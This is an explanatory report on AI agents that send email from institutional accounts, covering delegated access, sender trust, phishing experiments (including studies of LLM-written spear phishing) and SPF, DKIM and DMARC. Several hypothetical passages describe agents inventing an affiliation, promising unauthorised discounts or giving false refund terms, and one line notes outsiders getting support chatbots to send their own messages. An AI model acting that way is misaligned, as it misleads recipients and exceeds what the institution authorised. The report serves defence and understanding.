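# AI agents that send messages under an institution's name, and what they do to trust in the sender

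## What it means for an AI agent to send under an institution's name

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or a calendar, to carry out tasks over several steps. Some agents now send email from institutional accounts, which are mailboxes, domains or notice systems that recipients associate with an organisation and not only with a person. A company's support address is an institutional account, and so is an employee's work mailbox, because the employer's name follows the @ sign.

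A customer writes to an electricity supplier about a refund. Half an hour later a reply arrives from support@example.com. It states an amount, promises payment within five working days and ends "Sam, Customer Care". An employee named Sam may have typed it. The supplier's billing software may have put the amount into a template that somebody approved two years ago. Or an AI agent may have read the question, looked up the account, written the reply and sent it before anyone at the company saw it. The address is the same in each case, and the customer cannot tell from the message which of these happened.

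How the reply was produced matters to the customer mainly when the reply is wrong. Somebody at the supplier has read the template at least once, and Sam presumably knows the refund policy and has a manager. An agent writes new wording for every customer, as Sam does, but at a volume closer to the template's, and perhaps nobody has read any of it.

### Where an email carries a name

The institution's name appears most prominently in the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside the address or instead of it, such as "Example Energy Support". The sender can write anything there. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, describe an increasingly common abuse in which the display name shows a well-known person, brand or role but the address is unrelated.

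*Email Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) divides an email address, such as the one in the From field, at the @ sign. The domain name on the right belongs to whoever runs the mail system there, and only that operator can interpret the string on the left. So nobody outside the supplier can know what "support" refers to in support@example.com. It may be forty people in a call centre, one person, a ticketing system or an agent, and the supplier can swap one for another without changing the address.

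The domain is therefore the main thing that identifies an institution. It is also the part that a receiving mail system can test, using SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards for checking whether a domain's owner allowed its use in a message.

Email also has a Sender field for messages that one party writes and another sends. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) gives the example of a secretary sending a message for someone else, with the author's mailbox in the From field and the secretary's in the Sender field. If the author also sends the message, the Sender field is omitted. In principle this field would be a natural place to name an agent, but as Herr and Levine point out, mail programs handle it inconsistently, and the recipient might never see it.

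Two more addresses can differ from the visible one. A message's author can set a Reply-To address, which overrides the From address when the recipient presses "reply", so a customer who replies to check a message may be writing to a different mailbox from the one shown. Every message is also sent with a return address, to which mail systems report delivery failures. Crocker notes that this address need not resemble the author's. The receiving system copies it into the message's technical headers, where few people look.

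Each message also has an account behind it, the login that a person or program used to submit it to the mail system. Crocker observed in 2009 that mail servers had come to require an identity check at this point. The check establishes that the client holds valid credentials, but not who or what is using them.

None of this requires a human sender. Crocker's "users" of email can be people, organisations or processes, and his examples include bulk mailings on a timer and out-of-office replies. Resnick defines the author as the "person(s) or system(s) responsible for the writing of the message", so an agent can be an author under the 2008 standard. But Resnick also advises against putting a mailbox in the From field if it does not belong to the author. Suppose an employee tells an agent to "send a polite no" and the agent writes four paragraphs from her mailbox. One can argue either way about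 whether she is responsible for the writing, since she ordered the message and chose its gist but may not have seen a word of it. Resnick's secretary example does not help, because the secretary only transmits the message.

### How an agent gets to send

Before an agent can send from an existing account, the account's owner or administrator must grant it delegated access, which is permission for software to read messages in the account or send them from it.

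The agent's developer first chooses which permissions to request from the mail provider. Google offers one for sending only, described as "Send email on your behalf", and a separate one for viewing messages and settings. The account's owner sees these descriptions on a consent screen and accepts or refuses. If the owner accepts, the provider issues a token, a digital key that the agent's software presents with each later request.

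From then on, sending is one of several tools the model can use. Say the owner types an instruction to tell the Leeds office that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The software around the model has already given it a list of tools with a short description of each. The model outputs a call to the "send" tool with the recipient, subject and body filled in. The software passes the call to the mail provider along with the token, and the provider sends the message from the owner's account, as if the owner had pressed the button. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for linking the company's assistant Claude to Gmail and other Google services, describes this kind of set-up, in which Claude detects which tools a request calls for and can use them to send, reply and forward. Approval settings determine whether a person must agree before a message leaves.

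The permissions protect the account's owner and hardly anyone else. Google sorts them into tiers by how much of the user's data they expose, so permission to read a whole mailbox is in the strictest tier, "restricted", while permission only to send is one tier lower. That ranking makes sense for the owner, because an app that can only send can't read old mail. But the recipient, who may act on a wrong or unwanted message, never sees a consent screen. Google also has no permission for drafting alone. The one that covers drafts reads "Manage drafts and send emails", so an owner who wants an agent to write drafts but never send them has to rely on the agent's own settings to prevent sending.

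Workplace systems allow broader grants. Microsoft distinguishes between an app that acts for a signed-in user, and can access only what that user can, and an app that runs under its own identity with no user present. (Microsoft uses "delegated access" only for the first kind, but here the phrase covers both.) Only an administrator can approve the second kind. According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, an app with an administrator's consent to the general mail-sending permission can send as any user in the organisation.

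Microsoft also lets one user send from a colleague's mailbox or from a shared address such as a sales team's. The recipient's mail program shows that one person sent the message for another if the sender uses "Send on Behalf", but not if the sender uses "Send As", which only administrators can grant.

"Send on Behalf" identifies the sender less well when the sender is an agent than when it is a colleague. In Microsoft's illustration, Adele Vance sends a message on behalf of Pradeep Gupta, and the recipient can see both names. If an agent signed in as Adele and sent the message, the recipient would still see only Adele and Pradeep, because the system identifies the sender by the identity used to sign in. The agent would appear only if it had its own identity.

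The company's own picture of what happened can be incomplete too. An app can send a message through Outlook without saving a copy in the Sent Items folder. Unless an administrator has turned on the option that always saves one, the mailbox owner may find no trace there of a message sent under her name.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is an agent that sends email from an employee's mailbox. The From line shows the employee's name and the employer's domain, so recipients, many of whom know her personally, read the message as hers. Permission may come from both the organisation and the employee. On Claude's business plans, for instance, Anthropic requires an owner of the organisation's account to switch on the Gmail connection before any member can link a mailbox. The organisation thus decides that employees may use an agent for email, and the employee decides that this agent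 may use her mailbox, but neither decision concerns a particular message.

An agent that answers for a company's support desk writes with the company's authority. People who write to support@example.com expect an answer from the company, not from a particular employee, so they will take a sentence about refunds as the company's policy. If that sentence is mistaken, they are less likely to see it as one person's slip than if a named employee had sent it.

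Some organisations instead give an agent its own address on their domain. This separates the agent's mail from any employee's, which makes it easier to trace and to shut off. Recipients may recognise an agent from an address such as scheduling-agent@example.com, but they can't from one made of a first name and a surname, since the domain's operator decides what the part before the @ means. In both cases the message carries the organisation's domain and whatever standing that domain has.

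Finally, an agent may use a name it has no right to, even without forging an address. It can send from its own valid account and put a charity's name in the display field, or sign as the representative of a company it has no connection to. The technical checks do not examine the text that contains the false claim. The recipient sees only the name, and cannot tell whether the person running the agent told it to do this or the model made up the affiliation unprompted while trying to complete a task.

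### Three questions about one message

When AI agents send email, asking whether a message is "genuine" raises three questions that need separate answers: did it come from the account it names, did the institution authorise it, and are its contents true?

In the refund example, if a fraudster forged the supplier's address, the answer to the first question is no, and the customer should distrust the rest. But the reply could also come from the supplier's own account, sent by an agent the supplier had authorised to answer customers, and still be false because the supplier takes thirty days to pay refunds, not five. Inspecting the address would not expose that error.

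The answers can differ in other ways. An agent in an employee's mailbox might misread an instruction and use the real account to offer a client a discount that nobody at the company had agreed to. An outsider with no connection to the supplier might send customers an accurate but unauthorised warning about a power cut under the supplier's name. Even the first two questions can have different answers, since Herr and Levine acknowledge that some mail authorised by a domain's owner can still fail the technical checks.

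Authorisation is the hardest of the three to establish, because permission to use an account is not the same as permission to say a particular thing. An owner accepts a consent screen once, before the agent has written any messages, and this settles who may send. Whether the institution stands behind a particular message depends on the instructions it gave, the limits it set and whether anyone checked. Employees raise the same problem, and companies have long handled it with training, job descriptions and supervisors. Those arrangements rely on the employee knowing what she may promise. With an agent, somebody has to build equivalent limits into the system.

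### Sender trust

Most recipients who see a familiar name act on the message without asking any of these questions. Sender trust is a recipient's readiness to act on a message because of who appears to have sent it, without checking further.

Trusting a message because of the name on it is usually a sensible use of scarce attention rather than mere carelessness. Somebody who receives fifty messages a day and spends three minutes verifying each one loses two and a half hours. Email makes the problem worse than older channels did because it lets strangers write to each other with no prior arrangement, which Crocker counts among its core benefits. The recipient often has little besides the name to go on, and Crocker remarks that the email address has become the common way to represent identity online. A customer who gets a refund notice from the supplier's usual address, about a refund she asked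 for, has good reason to believe it.

Mail systems automate the same habit. A receiving system can keep a reputation for each domain and use it to decide how to treat new mail. Herr and Levine explain that once a message passes authentication, the receiving system can assume that the domain's owner authorised the use of the name and can count the message towards the domain's reputation. An agent's mail counts towards the same reputation as mail from everyone else who uses the domain.

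Sender trust works as long as the answers to the three questions tend to agree. When employees who know the rules write most of a company's mail, a real account is decent evidence that a message is authorised, and authorisation is decent evidence that it is true. How far that holds for an agent depends on how well it follows the company's rules and who reviews its work, and the recipient can see neither. Yet recipients' trust in the address carries over to the agent immediately. If an agent gains access to support@example.com, customers who have dealt with that address for years will read its first reply the same way they read earlier ones.

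## The West Point email test and later research on authority in phishing

Researchers have learned much of what they know about sender trust by sending people harmless imitations of phishing emails and counting how many recipients do as the email asks. A phishing email poses as a message from a trustworthy sender to obtain passwords, money or access. One early test took place in 2004 at the US Military Academy at West Point, where students have good reason to act on a message from an officer.

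### The colonel's email

Ferguson designed the exercise as a visiting professor at West Point and described it in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* (2005). Cadets already had lessons in computer security, but Ferguson predicted that at least 75% would still follow a link in an email that should look suspicious.

The test email to West Point cadets came from a fictitious colonel, Robert Melville. It told them there was a problem with their grade report and asked them to follow a link. Cadets treat a colonel's request as something to carry out, whatever the reason for it. They could have discovered that he didn't exist by checking the academy's address book, or by noticing that his office was supposedly on the seventh floor of Washington Hall, which they visited fairly often and which has no seventh floor.

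The email went to 512 of about 4,200 cadets, four chosen at random from each year group in each of the academy's 32 companies. More than 400, or 80%, followed the link. Among first-year cadets, 90% did, even though they had had four hours of security instruction. One cadet admitted doubting the email but trusted it because "it was from an Army colonel". Another said that any email containing the word "grade" got immediate attention.

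Those two explanations show the problem with using the test as evidence about rank. Every cadet in the sample got the colonel's message about grades, three weeks before the end of the semester. Nobody got the same message from a classmate or a clerk, so we can't tell how much of the 80% was due to the colonel. The academy's commandant had also happened to send seniors a real email three days earlier, telling them to come in and check their grade reports. Ferguson thought this had little effect, because only seniors received it and the sophomores and juniors clicked about as often. That seems fair, but end-of-semester worry about grades affected everyone.

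The academy repeated the exercise in September 2004 and November 2005 with almost the whole student body, about 4,100 cadets each time. In *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*, Dodge and Ferguson attribute the very high rate in the first test to the small sample. That explanation is not convincing, because the rate in a random sample of 512 should usually fall within four percentage points of the rate for the whole academy. The timing is a more likely reason. The later rounds compared different requests, such as following a link, opening an attachment or giving a social security number, so they do not isolate the effect of rank either.

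Most of the cadets who fell for the later emails said afterwards that they had found the messages odd but had responded anyway. They gave the sender the benefit of the doubt even though the imitation had not completely convinced them.

Before the first test, the academy's chief information officer objected to the original plan, which was to send a scolding email to every cadet who clicked. He argued that catching cadets out this way would damage their trust in his office, and proposed that the cadets in charge of computer security in the barracks run the exercise instead.

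### The same message from a friend and from a stranger

Three years later, *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reported the kind of comparison that the West Point test lacked, although it tested friendship rather than rank. In 2005, the researchers sent emails to Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. One group received a message that appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from public social network pages. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The researchers counted a success only if the student then entered a valid university username and password on a website whose address was clearly not the university's.

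In the friend group 72% did so, against 16% in the control group. Hoffman (2007) gives the counts as 349 of 487 students and 15 of 94. The control group is small, so its true rate might be nearer 10% or 24%, but the gap would still be wide. Both groups got the same message, so the name on it is the obvious explanation for the difference.

Even the 16% surprised the researchers, who thought the stranger's university address might have helped. If so, the institution's name alone had an effect, but they could not measure it because no group received the message from an outside address.

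Because of a programming mistake, 260 students in another part of the study received a garbled message that was addressed to somebody else and named the recipient as its original author. Even so, 53% of them handed over their passwords.

When the researchers revealed the experiment, many students insisted that somebody had broken into their email accounts. The researchers had only forged the sender, but these students assumed that a message with a friend's name on it must have come from that friend's account.

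### Authority against other kinds of persuasion

The Indiana result concerns familiarity rather than authority, because a friend has no power to give orders. Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues tested authority directly in *Breaching the Human Firewall* (2015). In a laboratory in South Australia, 121 students read 12 emails and rated on a five-point scale whether it was okay to click the link in each. Some emails carried an authority cue, a feature suggesting that the sender is entitled to be obeyed or believed. These emails seemed to come from a senior person or body and used firmer language. Others relied on scarcity (the offer will soon run out) or social proof (other people have already accepted), and the rest used none of these techniques.

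The emails were also of three types: genuine, generic phishing and spear phishing, which is tailored to its recipient. The spear-phishing emails differed from genuine university emails only in where the link led. Students judged the link safe in 77% of the genuine emails and 71% of the spear-phishing ones. When a spear-phishing email used authority, students did no better than chance at telling it from a genuine email, although the researchers had explained beforehand how to check where a link led.

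Averaged over all three types, emails with authority cues scored about a third of a point higher for safety than those using scarcity or social proof. They scored only 0.2 points higher than emails with no technique, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Among the generic phishing emails, those with no technique scored highest. Butavicius and colleagues suggest that pressure from a sender who shows no inside knowledge may make people suspicious. The study used only one email for each combination of type and technique, so a single oddly worded message could have shifted the result.

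Studies in real workplaces have far more participants. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) covers nine simulated spear-phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency cues, and employees were more likely to click when an authority cue was present. *Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing attacks* (Taib, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation with 56,000 participants at a multinational financial company. The five emails used authority, scarcity and social proof, separately or together. Social proof worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity.

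The results of smaller field tests conflict even more. Butavicius and colleagues report that Wright and others found authority the least effective technique in a 2014 study, while Halevi and others found it the most effective in a 2015 study.

People also click on links in messages that don't come from an authority. Schneier's *Spear Phishing Attacks* cites an experiment in which Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a link to photographs from a fictitious person. Of those who got it by email, 20% clicked. The most common reason they gave was curiosity (34%), while 27% said the message fitted what they were expecting and 16% thought they might know the sender.

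Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the studies asked different questions. Williams, Hinds and Joinson asked whether authority raises the click rate, and Taib and colleagues asked which technique raises it most, so authority can come second in one study and still have an effect in the other. A bigger difficulty is that these studies tested very few emails, even though they had tens of thousands of recipients. With only five or nine messages, one that arrives in the week of a staff survey or a pay review can decide the ranking. Authority also depends on the setting, since a colonel can give a cadet orders but a chief information officer may have little influence over a student in Adelaide.

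### Phishing emails written by AI

Language models have made it easy to tailor a message to its recipient. The first results to draw wide attention came from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 101 people, mostly from universities, to four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam lightly adapted to get past filters, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

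With about 25 people in each group, a single click moves the rate by four points, so the study is too small to rank the last three. It does show that an AI system could do roughly as well as experts. It provides little evidence about the sender's effect, because the successful emails differed from the spam in several ways at once. The experts' email claimed to come from an esteemed researcher at a leading university, but it also offered the recipients work that suited them. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, which are for models from 2024.

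Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found lower click rates in a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. About 10% of the people who were sent a personalised AI email clicked on the link. The rates for two generic emails were 4.1% for one written by a person and 3.7% for one written by an AI model. A senior researcher got the best results, with 24 clicks from 100 personalised emails, after spending seven minutes on each. The AI emails cost about three cents each.

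The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. The advantage of personalisation may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could send only generic emails to employees they found nothing about online, and these employees clicked less than others. In small comparison groups of employees with a public profile, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked on the generic emails.

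All the personalised emails in the study came from invented outsiders, such as conference organisers and training providers. The generic emails concerned the university's own business (a password for its file-sharing service and a survey on internal communication), and they did worse. Evidently, an official-looking subject matters less than a message that fits the recipient's work. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, opens with an imagined email that seems to come from a colleague. The study did not test how well a personalised AI email of that kind would work.

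*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question, but with a survey instead of real inboxes. The researchers asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs, including the first name of a coworker and a shared project. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person. Participants chose what they would do with each email, knowing that it was fake and AI-generated, which may have affected their judgment. They said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when GPT-4o had only their employer's name, and 43.0% of the time when it also had their job, their coworker's name and their project.

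The researchers afterwards sorted the emails by apparent sender:

| Apparent sender | Emails | Participants said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| A department or other entity | 258 | 31.0% |
| A named person | 878 | 35.1% |
| A named person who mentioned the participant's coworker | 300 | 47.3% |

The impersonal, official sender was the least effective. However, the model chose the senders, and it could mention a coworker only in the emails for which it had the most information. The result in the last row might therefore reflect other details in those emails rather than the coworker's name. The published totals allow a rough check. At the most detailed level, 300 emails mentioned the coworker and 58 did not, and participants would have opened the link in about 12 of those 58, or 21%. This suggests that the familiar name accounted for much of the effect, though 58 emails is a small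 sample.

Participants' comments show that an official sender does not always win trust. They cited the source of a message as a reason for doubt 84 times and as a reason for belief 61 times. One said that an email from the company's security team had "the air of authority". Others distrusted senders they had never heard from or could not verify. Participants also spotted fake messages by details that did not fit, such as a reference to lesson plans in a message to someone who never writes any.

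*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 35 AI-written emails. The more credible the sender seemed, the less suspicious people found the email (a correlation of −0.44). Personalisation had a slightly stronger association with lower suspicion (−0.49). Part of the correlation with credibility may arise because people who already suspect an email are unlikely to consider its sender credible.

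### Whether training helps

Employers can try to teach people who rely too heavily on names to check them, but the early evidence from West Point was discouraging. The academy held its November 2005 test within two weeks of security training, and Dodge and Ferguson saw little sign that the training had lowered the overall failure rate. Cadets who had also taken part the year before were more careful with links and attachments but kept giving away personal information.

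*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a far stronger test, an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and concluded that training as organisations usually provide it has "limited value". Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*.

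The researchers also tested embedded training, which shows people a lesson just after they click on a simulated phishing link. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, citing the researchers' conference talk, that training reduced phishing rates by just 1.7%. One reason may be that few people read the lesson. HR Dive reports that about three quarters of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging with it.

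Over the trial's ten emails, 56% of employees clicked on at least one bad link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. This figure is not comparable with the single-message rates of 80% at West Point and 10% in Germany. Still, an employer who sends enough tests should expect most of the staff to fail one eventually. People who read email all day for work will sometimes trust the wrong name, and a yearly course does not seem to change that much.

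### An executive, a supplier and an invoice

Criminals combine cues that experiments try to test separately. In September 2026 Microsoft described a campaign of more than a million emails, most of them to people in the United States, that it had detected between August 3 and 5. The senders posed as chief executives and other senior managers and asked the accounts departments of those managers' companies for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. Each email included a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and an invented conversation about the purchase between the executive and ServiceNow's president.

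An accounts clerk who got this email would see an instruction from the top of the company, a supplier's branding, and what looked like a record of two senior people agreeing on the payment. Each part appears to confirm the others, although the same criminals made all of them. The clerk's ordinary checks, such as whether there is an invoice and whether somebody senior has approved it, would seem to have been done already.

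The evidence that AI helped is indirect. The code behind the emails contained long explanatory comments and had a very uniform structure, both of which are common in AI output. Microsoft cautions that these signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced. Microsoft also does not report how many companies paid, so the campaign is better evidence that criminals expect the method to work than that it works.

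The criminals never controlled the accounts whose names they used. The display names did not match the sending addresses, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into ServiceNow or the other organisations. The experiments have the same limit, because the Indiana researchers forged their senders and the senders in the West Point and German experiments were invented. A recipient who looked closely could find a mistake, such as a reference to a seventh floor that did not exist or a web address that did not belong to the university.

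The research supports the inference that people comply more readily when a message seems to come from somebody they know or who has authority over them. The evidence is stronger for familiarity than for authority, whose effect varies with the setting and the request. But most of this evidence concerns imitated senders. When an agent writes from a company's real support address, or an intruder writes from a hijacked one, a careful recipient will find no mistake in the sender's details.

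## The FBI's false cyber alert of 2021 and what email authentication proves

On November 13, 2021, an outsider got a genuine FBI system to email a false warning of a cyberattack to tens of thousands of people. The West Point cadets could have discovered that their colonel did not exist, but anyone who checked the sender of this warning would have found a real FBI address, ending in @ic.fbi.gov, on a message sent from an FBI server.

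The FBI blamed a "software misconfiguration", according to Michigan Public's *Hackers sent spam emails from FBI accounts, agency confirms* (2021). This let the outsider send mail through the Law Enforcement Enterprise Portal, which the bureau normally uses to communicate with state and local police. iTnews' *FBI email infrastructure hijacked to send out fake messages* quotes the FBI's statement that the server only sent the portal's notifications and was not part of its corporate email service. The outsider could therefore write as the FBI without getting into any employee's mailbox. No AI was involved, but outsiders have since got companies' support chatbots to send their own messages in a similar way.

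Estimates of the scale differ somewhat. Michigan Public cites NBC News's figure of 100,000 recipients, while Inquirer Technology's *Hackers compromise FBI email system, send thousands of messages* (2021) puts the number of messages in the tens of thousands.

A data officer at the spam-tracking group Spamhaus told The Record that worried organisations swamped FBI offices with calls and emails (*Official FBI email server hacked, used to send fake threat*). The messages had passed two technical checks, SPF and DKIM, so spam filters let them through. The text gave recipients good reasons to doubt the warning, since it contained numerous spelling mistakes and accused a named security researcher of carrying out the supposed attack. But recipients who judged the warning only by its sender had no reason to doubt it, and the FBI routinely emails companies about cyber threats, so hearing from it was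 not unusual.

The FBI took the server offline, fixed the flaw and told its partners to disregard the emails. Spamhaus also warned the public that the emails were fake even though they came from the FBI's infrastructure. The fake emails passed the authentication checks because those checks verify only where a message comes from.

### How a receiving system checks a domain

For most of email's history, anyone could write any address in the From field, which Herr and Levine describe as "trivially forged". SPF, DKIM and DMARC now make the domain in that address harder to forge. All three rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where a domain's owner can publish information about it.

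The oldest approach to email authentication is SPF (Sender Policy Framework), in which a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving system looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the delivering server is on it.

SPF has a gap because it checks the return address, not the one the recipient sees. A fraudster can register a domain, list a server for it, and use that domain in the return address. The message then passes SPF even if the From line reads support@example.com.

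DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a cryptographic signature instead of a list. The sending system signs the message with a private key and attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving system fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. A valid signature means that the signing domain's owner has taken some responsibility for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the From line either. Herr and Levine point out that a message can have a valid signature from any domain, including a criminal's.

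DMARC closes both gaps by tying the results to the visible From address. The check has four steps:

1. The receiving system reads the domain in the From address and looks for a DMARC record in the DNS.
2. It runs SPF and DKIM, and notes which domain each of them verified.
3. It compares those domains with the one in the From address. If they match, they are in "alignment". By default the match can be loose, so foo.example.com aligns with news.example.com because both belong to example.com. An owner who chooses strict alignment requires the two to be identical.
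4. The message passes if at least one of SPF and DKIM passes with an aligned domain. Otherwise it fails.

The fraudster who passed SPF with a separate domain fails at the third step, because that domain has nothing to do with example.com.

The policy in the DMARC record partly determines what happens to a message that fails. Under "none", the domain's owner expresses no preference. "Quarantine" means that the owner considers the message suspicious, and receiving systems usually put it in the spam folder. "Reject" means that the owner considers the failure a clear sign of misuse, so the receiving system can refuse the message. The receiving system doesn't have to follow the policy.

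A receiving system can have good reason to accept mail that fails authentication, because legitimate mail sometimes fails too. A mailing list that adds a footer to each message can invalidate the original signature. For the same reason, domain owners often start with a policy of "none" and ask receiving systems for reports on mail that uses their domain. The reports can reveal fraudsters and any of the owner's own systems that somebody forgot to set up properly.

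Passing email authentication shows only that the domain owner approved the server or signing key in advance, for all mail sent with it. The FBI had approved the portal's server, but nobody there had approved the warning.

The standards also don't check the part of the address before the @ sign. The company's own mail system controls whether somebody logged in as sam@example.com can send as director@example.com. From a pass, the recipient can therefore only partly answer the first of the three questions about a message, whether it came from the account it names. The recipient can't tell from a pass whether anyone approved the wording or the contents are true.

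### Four messages to one customer

Suppose the electricity supplier that owns example.com has set up all three standards and chosen the "reject" policy. A customer who is waiting for a refund might receive any of these messages:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | What the results establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster forges support@example.com from an outside server | Fails, or passes for an unrelated domain | No valid signature, or one from an unrelated domain | Fails | Nothing links the message to the supplier |
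| A fraudster registers the lookalike domain examp1e.com, with a digit 1 for the letter l, and writes from it | Passes | Passes | Passes | The owner of examp1e.com authorised the use of examp1e.com |
| An intruder writes from an employee's hijacked mailbox | Passes | Passes | Passes | The message came through the supplier's mail system |
| The supplier's AI agent promises a refund in five days, when the supplier takes thirty | Passes | Passes | Passes | The message came through the supplier's mail system |

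The customer will probably never see the forged message if her mail provider follows the supplier's policy. The lookalike message reaches her because the fraudster owns its domain, as Proofpoint's *AI-Accelerated Impersonation* notes of such attacks in general. She could still spot the digit if she looked very closely.

The intruder's message, the agent's mistake and a correct reply from Sam in customer care would all produce the same authentication results, because the same domain sent them by the same route. The checks identify the domain, but not who wrote a message, what the writer intended or whether the message is true. To know that an agent wrote the reply, the customer would need something extra, such as a label or a credential of the agent's own.

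An agent that sends from an employee's mailbox passes the checks without extra setup, since its mail leaves through the company's usual mail provider. If the agent's developer sends the mail from its own servers, the company must first add those servers to its SPF list or have them sign the mail with its DKIM key. Until then, the agent's messages will fail DMARC and can end up in the spam folder, even if they are accurate. Once the agent is configured correctly, its false messages can reach the inbox too, because the checks don't test accuracy.

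Proofpoint, which sells email security services, recommends the same authentication for agents' mail as for human mail. This is sensible protection against forgery, but it also means an agent's errors carry the same authentication as the company's other mail.

### Hijacked accounts in companies

Criminals have long exploited the fact that a real account passes every check. In lateral phishing, an intruder takes over an employee's account and uses it to send phishing emails to colleagues and outside contacts. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All the organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company whose staff took part in the research.

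The researchers found 1,902 lateral phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. They had picked 23 of those organisations because they had already reported such an attack, so the 33 cannot show how common these attacks are. The study's other 69 organisations were a random sample of Barracuda's customers, and 10 of them, or 14%, had at least one incident in seven months. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 25%.

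To decide whether a phishing email was lateral, the researchers had to rule out forgery, and they accepted a pass on SPF or DKIM as one sign that the email wasn't forged. Mail systems normally count a pass in a message's favor, but when the message was already known to be malicious, a pass was evidence that somebody had broken into the sender's account.

The hijacked accounts sent phishing emails to about 101,000 people, some 42,000 of them in the same organisation as the account. Ho and colleagues estimate that at least 11% of the hijackers (17) took over another account there, for a total of 23 new accounts. The median success rate was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted.

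This is much lower than the 72% of Indiana students who gave a password to a supposed friend, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers could count a success only if the second account then sent phishing emails of its own, so the total leaves out any colleague who gave up a password that the intruder never used in that way. The study is good evidence that hijacked accounts are a common problem, but it provides little evidence of how readily people trust them.

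Only 7% of the 180 incidents involved a message tailored to the organisation or the recipient, even though the hijackers could have read an employee's mail and written something that fitted it. Just three incidents involved messages that addressed recipients by name. The typical email was about a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues suggest that sending personal messages to hundreds of people in 2018 would have required automation that the hijackers did not consider worthwhile. In the German university experiment, a personalised AI email cost about three cents, so hijackers may start to tailor more of their messages.

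Some hijackers took more trouble. In one case the intruder answered recipients who replied to ask whether the email was genuine, and deleted the traces from the employee's mailbox. Recipients can't verify a suspicious message by replying to it if the intruder is reading the replies. Calling a number they already have would be safer.

Since authentication could not catch these emails, the researchers built a detector that checked for unusual behaviour, using signals such as an email's number of recipients. It caught 87% of the known attacks and raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails. A similar detector might flag an agent that suddenly wrote to hundreds of strangers, but it would be much less likely to flag one that gave a single customer the wrong refund date.

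### The University of Pennsylvania emails

On October 31, 2025, an intruder used several University of Pennsylvania addresses linked to the Graduate School of Education to send abusive mass emails to students, staff, alumni and parents (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2025). They insulted the university's admissions and security practices and urged people to stop donating. A university spokesperson called the emails "obviously a fake".

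The person who claimed responsibility told the news site BleepingComputer that the emails had gone to roughly 700,000 people. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) later repeated the hacker's figure. According to the same account, the hacker lost access to a compromised employee account but could still use Salesforce Marketing Cloud, a bulk email service, and sent the messages from there.

The university later confirmed that the intruder had got in by impersonating someone and had reached Marketing Cloud, among other systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn says info compromised in data breach has been ‘mischaracterized’* (2025). It disputed the hacker's claim to have data on 1.2 million people. The university finished its own review in January 2026, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reported, and 18 graduates had sued by then or soon after.

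If the hacker's version is right, shutting the employee's account did not stop the intruder from writing as the university, because the mailing service gave the intruder separate access. The same problem can arise with delegated access. An organisation that lets several services or agents send messages under its name needs a list of them and a way to cut each one off.

The university was right to call the emails fake in that it had not approved them, but they came from its own mailing system. Its staff misjudged this at first. On the day of the emails, an IT manager at its communication school told colleagues that malicious individuals seemed to have accessed an email list. The Indiana students had made the opposite mistake, taking a forged sender for a break-in. It is hard to tell the two apart from the message alone.

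Few recipients can have believed that the university was insulting itself, since trust in a sender does not extend to content this implausible. The FBI hoax was more plausible because the FBI might well send a warning about hackers. An agent's mistakes are likely to be even more plausible, since they usually concern the ordinary business that recipients expect from the sender's address.

### How widely organisations use the standards

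DMARC protects a domain only if its owner publishes a record with a policy of "quarantine" or "reject", which is known as enforcement. DMARCguard's *DMARC Adoption 2026* covers about 5.5 million domains, of which 30.4% publish a DMARC record and 12.8% enforce it. SPF is more common, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains.

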